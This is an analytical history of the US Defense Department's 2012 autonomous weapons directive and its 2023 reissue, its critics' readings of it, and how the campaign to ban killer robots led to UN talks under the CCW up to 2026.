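The glossary defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can select and engage targets on its own once activated. According to *A human touch* (Saxon, 2016), the drafters based the definition on selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to concentrate on the lethal function, where human judgment and the laws of war apply. The definition includes human-supervised weapons, which are designed to let an operator "on the loop" stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

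A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire. Homing missiles that need no guidance after launch also count, provided that operating procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. Saxon thought the boundary with autonomous weapons was disappearing. His example was a new American anti-ship missile that the United States called semi-autonomous, although it could fly hundreds of miles and then identify and destroy a ship without human oversight.

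### Ordinary approval, senior review and the waiver

Paragraph 4.c lists three uses that need only the approvals that any new weapon needs:

- Semi-autonomous weapons may apply any kind of force, including lethal force against people.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend manned installations and platforms against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, but may not select humans as targets.
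- Autonomous weapons, supervised or not, may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by some forms of electronic attack.

Scharre calls these the "green light" classes and says that everything else gets a "yellow light". The directive bans no class of weapon outright. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a yellow-light weapon before formal development, roughly when the large spending starts, and again before fielding.

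Before development, the three officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the commander's time frame and limits failures. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require trained operators, working safeguards, a completed legal review and results from realistic tests.

If the military need is urgent, the three approving officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive these requirements, except for the legal review. Human Rights Watch took this to mean that testing and design safeguards could be dropped. Scharre later described the clause as a way to bypass the approval process entirely. The wording allows his reading, since the section that can be waived begins with the three approvals. In 2012 this made little practical difference, because the officials who could ask for a waiver were the ones whose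 approval it would replace.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed unmanned vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, mines or unexploded ordnance. Excluding mines matters because a mine, once armed, also attacks without further human intervention. As a Defense Department directive, it also does not bind the CIA, which was carrying out its own drone strikes.

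### Four weapons under the directive

**A ship's gun that shoots down missiles.** A gun like Phalanx picks its own targets once the crew switches it on, so it is an autonomous weapon. If the crew can stop it, it is a human-supervised one, and using it to defend a manned ship needs only ordinary approval. (*Industrial Robot* reported that supervised systems such as Patriot fell outside the directive, but the glossary expressly includes them.) The 2012 text does not make clear whether shooting at a piloted aircraft means selecting a human as a target. Scharre's later notes treat aircraft as objects, so on that reading the gun would still qualify for ordinary approval. Under the glossary, a supervised weapon must also be designed to let the crew intervene in time, and with a gun that reacts faster than people do, the crew may be able to do so only in theory. On an unmanned ship, the same gun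 would have needed senior review.

Human Rights Watch would class an armed drone as semi-autonomous as long as a pilot chooses each target. Breaking Defense later put the remotely piloted Reaper outside the directive, although the exclusions do not mention armed drones. If the drone is semi-autonomous, paragraph 4.c.(1) requires that it be designed not to select and engage new targets when its radio link fails. It may still finish an attack on a target that the operator had already selected. A drone built to look for new targets on its own would be autonomous, and would need senior review before it could use lethal force. The 2012 glossary does not define "specific target groups", so it is unclear whether an operator could select only one column of tanks, or all the tanks in a valley, before losing contact.

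Harpy is a loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars and attacks any it finds without human approval. Nobody has selected the particular radar it attacks, and it is not defending a base or ship, so an American equivalent would need senior review. The third class of weapons exempt from that review includes electronic attack as an example, and the glossary lists "antiradiation weapons", which home in on radar emissions, under that term. But the class permits only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and Harpy attacks by destroying the radar.

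How an operator used the munition could also change its category. It resembles a semi-autonomous homing missile if the operator knows of a particular radar and launches it so that its seeker should find only that one, but it is autonomous if the operator sends it to see what is there. Scharre applies much the same test to Brimstone, a British missile. Several Brimstones fired together can divide targets among themselves, but they cannot loiter, so the operator has to know beforehand that targets are present. Gubrud asked how the department would classify two cancelled Lockheed Martin missiles that were meant to wander over an area looking for tanks, radars or people. By Scharre's test they would be autonomous, though the 2012 text does not mention loitering.

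If a soldier decides on each shot, as in the announced use of the Samsung robot in Korea, a sentry robot is semi-autonomous and needs only ordinary approval. If it selects and fires at people by itself, it would need senior review even under human supervision, because the exception for defending installations excludes human targets. It would also need this review if it used non-lethal ammunition, since the third class covers only force against equipment. The department could approve the robot after the review.

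"Target selection" means deciding that a target is to be engaged, but it is hard to say what a soldier has to do to make that selection. Gubrud asked whether a spoken OK or a gesture would be enough. A robot with a switch for automatic fire raises a further problem, because the 2012 categories depend largely on intended use. Combatant commanders may not employ or modify a weapon outside the permitted uses without approval, but a robot that can be switched to automatic fire is easier to misuse than one that would have to be rebuilt.

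### A moratorium, or permission to proceed

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many readers believed it did. Human Rights Watch found in it a "basic requirement" for a human in the loop when lethal force is used, and *New US policy*, a page by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, makes the same claim. So did a US colonel working on defences against drones in 2021, whom CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls "simply wrong". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that later rewrote it, explained in War on the Rocks that the omission was intentional. Paragraph 4.a also applies the standard of human judgment to autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further human intervention, so the standard cannot require a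 person to approve every target.

Heyns considered the directive a form of moratorium. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium" with possible waivers, lasting up to ten years, and welcomed it as a first step towards a permanent ban. This reading treats the senior review as an exception to a prohibition, but the directive contains no prohibition. The ten years come from paragraph 7, under which the whole directive, including its permissions, would expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it or certified it as current within five years. A Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything" and that the date was routine.

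In practice, the directive may have looked like a moratorium. Kendall told Scharre that no weapon had yet been autonomous enough to trigger the review. Perhaps nobody wanted to build one, but some officers believed that the rules forbade it, and others may not have known how to request a review. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to start one.

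Human Rights Watch made a stronger case about the directive's gaps. It objected that the directive left its standard undefined, did not cover the CIA, and left exports to existing procedures. It also thought that tests could hardly prove beforehand that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances, because realistic conditions are difficult to recreate, especially when an enemy changes tactics. And it doubted that voluntary restraint would last if rivals fielded such weapons.

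In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud 2012), Gubrud first summarized the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." That is a fair description of what autonomous weapons could do without senior review, and he added that the department could still approve ones that target people. By September 2013 he was calling the policy "full speed ahead". This goes further than the text, which does not order anyone to build a lethal autonomous weapon and requires two rounds of senior approval for one. His better argument was that companies could develop all the sensors and software for finding and tracking people in semi-autonomous weapons without any extra signature, and that removing the operator afterwards might take only a trivial modification.

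Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the directive offered "more ambiguity and flexibility than structure". She pointed out that a weapon that does not target humans can still kill them, since an attack on a generator may kill dialysis patients. She thought the legal review was probably the strongest clause, and it is the only requirement that the 2012 waiver could not remove. But if Schmitt was right that such reviews would not block autonomous weapons as a class, it would restrain only particular designs.

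Carpenter expected the review to force the Pentagon to answer the human rights groups. Gubrud replied in the comments that officials would simply say they had no intention of using the weapons where civilians were at risk. An official who had helped draft the directive said something similar to reporters. Asked about the hardest judgments, he gave the example of two cars, one carrying an ally and the other an enemy, and said, "We don't want to build a robot for that."

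Scharre's own assessment is the closest to the directive's text. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), he said that the directive laid out a process but gave no overarching policy guidance. An official could follow every step and still not know whether the department wanted lethal autonomous weapons.

### The reissue of 2023

The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. According to Scharre's line-by-line notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), the phrase about human judgment and the core definition of an autonomous weapon did not change. The two-stage review also stayed, but the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman, and different under secretaries handled the technical side of each stage.

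Some changes tightened the rules. A "specific target group" now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. That would settle the doubt about the drone over the valley. A weapon must now stay within the geographic area its commander intended, as well as the time frame. A sentry robot with an automatic mode can no longer count as semi-autonomous, and substantial changes to an approved autonomous weapon require a new review. A new working group advises developers on whether they need a review.

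Other changes loosened the rules. Supervised weapons may now defend unmanned vehicles without senior review, so the gun on the unmanned ship no longer needs it. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the old text said "ensure". Any one of the senior officials can request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer expressly exempts the legal review, although separate directives still govern such reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed the chance to clarify the standard of human judgment.

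The 2023 version was probably still in force in December 2026, though the latest firm evidence is from July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treated it as current and referred to a "pending update". The article also noted that some weapons capable of full autonomy were in service as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone".

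## How the issue moved from campaign groups to the UN treaty

In 2009 Carpenter asked people at leading humanitarian disarmament organisations about autonomous weapons. These organisations work to ban weapons such as landmines and cluster munitions because of the harm they do to people. Many were bemused by her question, since civilians faced far more serious threats than weapons nobody had deployed. She recounts on Duck of Minerva that one person told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Less than four years later, some of the best-known of these organisations were campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons.

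### The Red Cross president in San Remo

On 8 September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave the opening speech at a conference on the laws of war in San Remo, Italy. In the text published in *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012), he discusses cyber attacks, then remote-controlled weapons, and finally robots.

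He distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones. Automated weapons, such as sentry guns and some anti-vehicle mines, detect a particular type of target and fire by themselves. Whether they can discriminate well enough depends on their sensors and programming. Autonomous weapons would learn, or adapt to changing circumstances. Nobody had built one, and he called building one "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible". He wanted the legal, ethical and societal issues considered before anyone developed or deployed such weapons. But he said that a robot could be programmed to behave more ethically and cautiously than a human being. Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, said in closing the conference that he doubted there would be an accountability gap, because a person switches on every robot at some point.

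Carpenter dates the start of the change to this speech because the Red Cross had acknowledged the ethical issues. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), two political scientists at the University of Cambridge, disagree in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*. They call the speech "hardly a call to urgent action" and think Kellenberger preferred regulation to a ban.

He did not ask for a ban, but their quotations make the speech seem milder than it was. His remark about sensors and programming concerned automated weapons, and they leave out his doubt that autonomous weapons were possible at all. His passage on fewer civilian casualties was also about cyber operations and remote-controlled weapons. Carpenter's reading is closer to the text, and the ICRC later wrote that it first publicly expressed concern about autonomous weapons in 2011.

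It is harder to tell whether anyone acted on the speech. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the subject first appeared in one of her organisation's internal planning memos in October 2011, a month after San Remo. That fits Carpenter's account, but something other than the speech could have prompted the memo. Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, had called for a ban in an article in April 2011. She is married to Steve Goose, the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division.

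### Article 36 and the meeting in New York

In March 2008, the British campaigner Richard Moyes said he was interested in working for a ban on killer robots once the cluster munitions campaign was over. He found little support from his employer. In 2011 he left and founded Article 36 with Thomas Nash, the coordinator of the cluster munitions campaign. Nash said they could not find an existing organisation that would let them work on whichever weapons they thought needed attention.

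On 5 March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes the group as the first non-governmental organisation (NGO) to do so. This is true only if ICRAC does not count as an NGO, since the signatories in Berlin had demanded a prohibition in 2010. But ICRAC was a group of academics, while the founders of Article 36 knew how to run an international campaign.

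Seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to campaign together. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) lists them as ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November and list a different seven, without ICRAC. In their account, Human Rights Watch invited Sharkey only after the others had agreed on a campaign. The October date is more reliable, because the campaign published it only six months after the meeting and Article 36 also gives October, so ICRAC was probably there from the beginning.

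Carpenter writes that nine organisations joined the steering committee within a month of *Losing Humanity*'s publication, but seven of them had agreed to campaign a month before it came out. If those seven were following Human Rights Watch, they were following its decision to take part, not its report.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, relying on their interview with Wareham, credit Williams with coining the term "killer robots". Williams may have given the campaign its name, but Sparrow had already used the term as the title of his 2007 paper.

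### Why the disarmament groups changed their minds

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter examines why some causes become global campaigns while others do not. She studied how issues rose and fell among organisations concerned with human security, and from 2007 she closely followed three campaigns, one about autonomous weapons, one seeking amends for civilians harmed in lawful attacks, and one opposing infant male circumcision. She concluded that a few organisations act as gatekeepers because of their position in the network. Others join when these organisations adopt an issue, but an issue they refuse usually fails to gain support. ICRAC's founders had been persistent, but in her view they needed the support of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch.

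Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen compared six disarmament campaigns, beginning with the one against landmines in 1992. They mapped the links between organisations' websites to find the most central ones, interviewed campaigners, and traced individual careers through sources such as LinkedIn profiles. They found the same people working in successive campaigns. Wareham, for example, had worked on landmines, cluster munitions and small arms before she coordinated the campaign against killer robots. They count eight organisations on that campaign's steering committee, seven of which had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who were.

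They argue that when one campaign winds down, its professionals look for another that suits their skills and hurry to define the new issue before others do. On this view, Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012 because Article 36 had already done so.

Their evidence about careers is strong, but the timing fits their explanation less well. The Convention on Cluster Munitions came into force in August 2010, more than two years before the New York meeting. By then many of the same people were busy with campaigns against nuclear weapons and against explosive weapons in populated areas. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told the researchers that three parallel campaigns had made money and attention scarce, which would be surprising if spare capacity had produced the third, against killer robots.

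The evidence for competition is also weak. Wareham said that the October 2011 memo went around Human Rights Watch for about a year "with no particular urgency". If so, it was still circulating months after Article 36's announcement, though the researchers write that Human Rights Watch began work soon after that announcement. Nobody they quote says that the organisation feared losing control of the issue.

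They also claim that ICRAC wanted regulation and that the professionals replaced this with a ban because a ban suited their experience. Wareham did tell them, "We don't do arms control." But ICRAC's mission statement had listed a prohibition for discussion in 2009, and its chair, Sharkey, described his 2012 article *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* as "a call for the prohibition of autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots". The campaign did drop ICRAC's proposed limits on remotely controlled drones, which simplified the demand and spared governments from discussing a weapon they were already using.

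When a reader of Carpenter's blog suggested spare capacity as an explanation, she replied that many such factors mattered, but that they often worked through relations between issues and organisations. Her theory better explains why so many groups joined once Human Rights Watch was involved, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen better explain who was ready to do the work. Neither account establishes why Human Rights Watch became interested in the autumn of 2011.

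### The launch in London and the model of blinding lasers

About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London on 22 April 2013, the day before the public launch. Sharkey told them that his years of work with the media had felt "like shouting down a wind tunnel". *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) records that the campaigners easily agreed that people should control attacks, but not on where to draw the line. Some systems that defend ships against missiles seemed useful and acceptable even though they were highly autonomous. The campaigners also worried that whatever they left out of a ban would look legitimate. Participants in the workshop on law concluded that it was too early to define the weapons, since negotiators usually settle definitions last.

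Goose proposed the ban on blinding lasers as a model. In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them. Goose thought the ban had succeeded because people felt there should be no such weapon. He expected people to feel the same disgust, which he called the "ugh" factor, at machines that decide to kill.

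The ban on blinding lasers showed that states could prohibit a weapon without waiting for victims, and that they could do it in the CCW. It was less useful for judging how hard it would be to ban killer robots. Schmitt pointed out that states had given up little with blinding lasers, whereas Goose himself told the conference that advanced armed forces saw ever greater autonomy as the future of warfare.

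On 23 April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for national laws and a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) also drew attention to the report that Heyns was about to present to the UN Human Rights Council. The campaigners had not chosen a forum for a treaty, but they would soon be able to hear from governments at the Council.

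### Twenty states in Geneva

Heyns presented his report on 30 May. Twenty states then spoke, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). Article 36 counted 24 and the United Nations Association in Britain 26, perhaps because some speakers represented groups of states. None of the speakers opposed further discussion.

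The United Kingdom was the only state to declare its opposition to a moratorium or a ban. It considered existing international law sufficient. UNA-UK reported that Nash called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" because Britain had held no public or parliamentary debate on the subject. Article 36 noted that the European Union also thought existing law sufficient but wanted talks in an arms-control forum.

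Britain was isolated, but only Pakistan asked for a ban, like the one on blinding lasers. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Brazil said that robots should not make lethal decisions, and Switzerland said that states should never delegate the use of lethal force. The United States, Germany and Austria were willing to continue talking.

The debate's most practical result was a suggestion from Brazil and France that the CCW take up the subject. This was a drawback for campaigners who had wanted a ban to cover policing as well as war, because the Human Rights Council could consider both, while the CCW deals with armed conflict. The CCW's advantage was that its members included the countries most advanced in developing the weapons, among them the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

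### France prepares the ground

On 8 October France told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York that the debate was about what part people should have in decisions to use lethal force. It said a useful discussion would need military, legal and technical expertise and all the states concerned. At a campaign event on 21 October, France said it had been consulting other governments and would propose talks in the CCW in November, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013).

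Pakistan wanted international regulation of both drones and autonomous weapons, and named the CCW as one possible forum. Egypt asked for rules before anyone developed or deployed lethal robots. Michael Meier represented the United States at briefings by the campaign and by a UN research institute. ICRAC issued a statement in which 272 scientists in 37 countries called for a ban. By the end of the committee's session, 15 more states had given their views for the first time. France could go to Geneva knowing that no one had openly opposed the idea of talks.

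### The mandate of 15 November

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the CCW's annual meeting. On 11 November, he proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". It was still unclear which weapons were of concern, and several states said this was why experts needed to start work. Simon-Michel said he had made the wording broad on purpose, because the talks were supposed to help define the problem.

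*CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the bargaining over the mandate's text. India asked for a reference to the "objectives and purposes" of the CCW and got it. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, without success. ICRAC had warned that the word "emerging" might discourage states from examining weapons they already had. It also objected to the word "lethal", because weapons that attack only equipment could still be destabilising, especially if they reacted to each other in unexpected ways.

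Pakistan again supported a ban most strongly, citing blinding lasers and an earlier CCW protocol on fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. The United States asked for as much time as possible, but described the subject as "future systems that operate without human intervention", which would have kept the discussion away from American weapons already in service.

On Friday afternoon the meeting adopted the mandate, with the talks extended to four days, from 13 to 16 May 2014. Simon-Michel was to chair them and report to the CCW's next annual meeting. According to Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013), he would write the report "under his own responsibility", meaning that the participants did not have to approve it. No state could therefore block it by objecting to its wording. In an e-mail to the magazine, Simon-Michel called the May meeting "a first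 step toward building a common understanding" and said it was too early to predict the result.

Any of the CCW's 117 members could have blocked the mandate, and campaigners were not certain it would pass until the chairman brought down his gavel. Nobody objected, most likely because the mandate required so little of states. It provided for four days of discussion, with no negotiations and no agreed definition. A state that disliked where the talks were going could still block the next mandate. Even Britain, which had opposed a ban in May, supported the meeting.

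The campaign suggested that diplomats in Geneva also wanted a new subject for the CCW to work on. The Conference on Disarmament, which meets in the same city, had done no substantive work since 1997, and the diplomats did not want the CCW to end up the same way.

### A forum that could move slowly

The CCW's consensus rule made it easy for states to agree to talks but harder to get a ban. Governments had negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, where no single state could veto them. In *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it hoped for a sixth CCW protocol but insisted that the decision to hold talks there did not prevent work elsewhere.

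In 2014 delegates debated whether to meet for four days or five the following year. Human Rights Watch (2014) complained that eight or nine days of informal talks over two years could hardly count as serious consideration. In April 2015 Human Rights Watch (2015) still considered the CCW the right place for the work, but it asked the treaty's members not to "go slow" or "aim low", habits it blamed for the treaty's past failures. The experts met informally three times, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

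On 21 November 2026, a CCW conference in Geneva agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but did not agree that it would be legally binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW now had 128 members and still decided by consensus.
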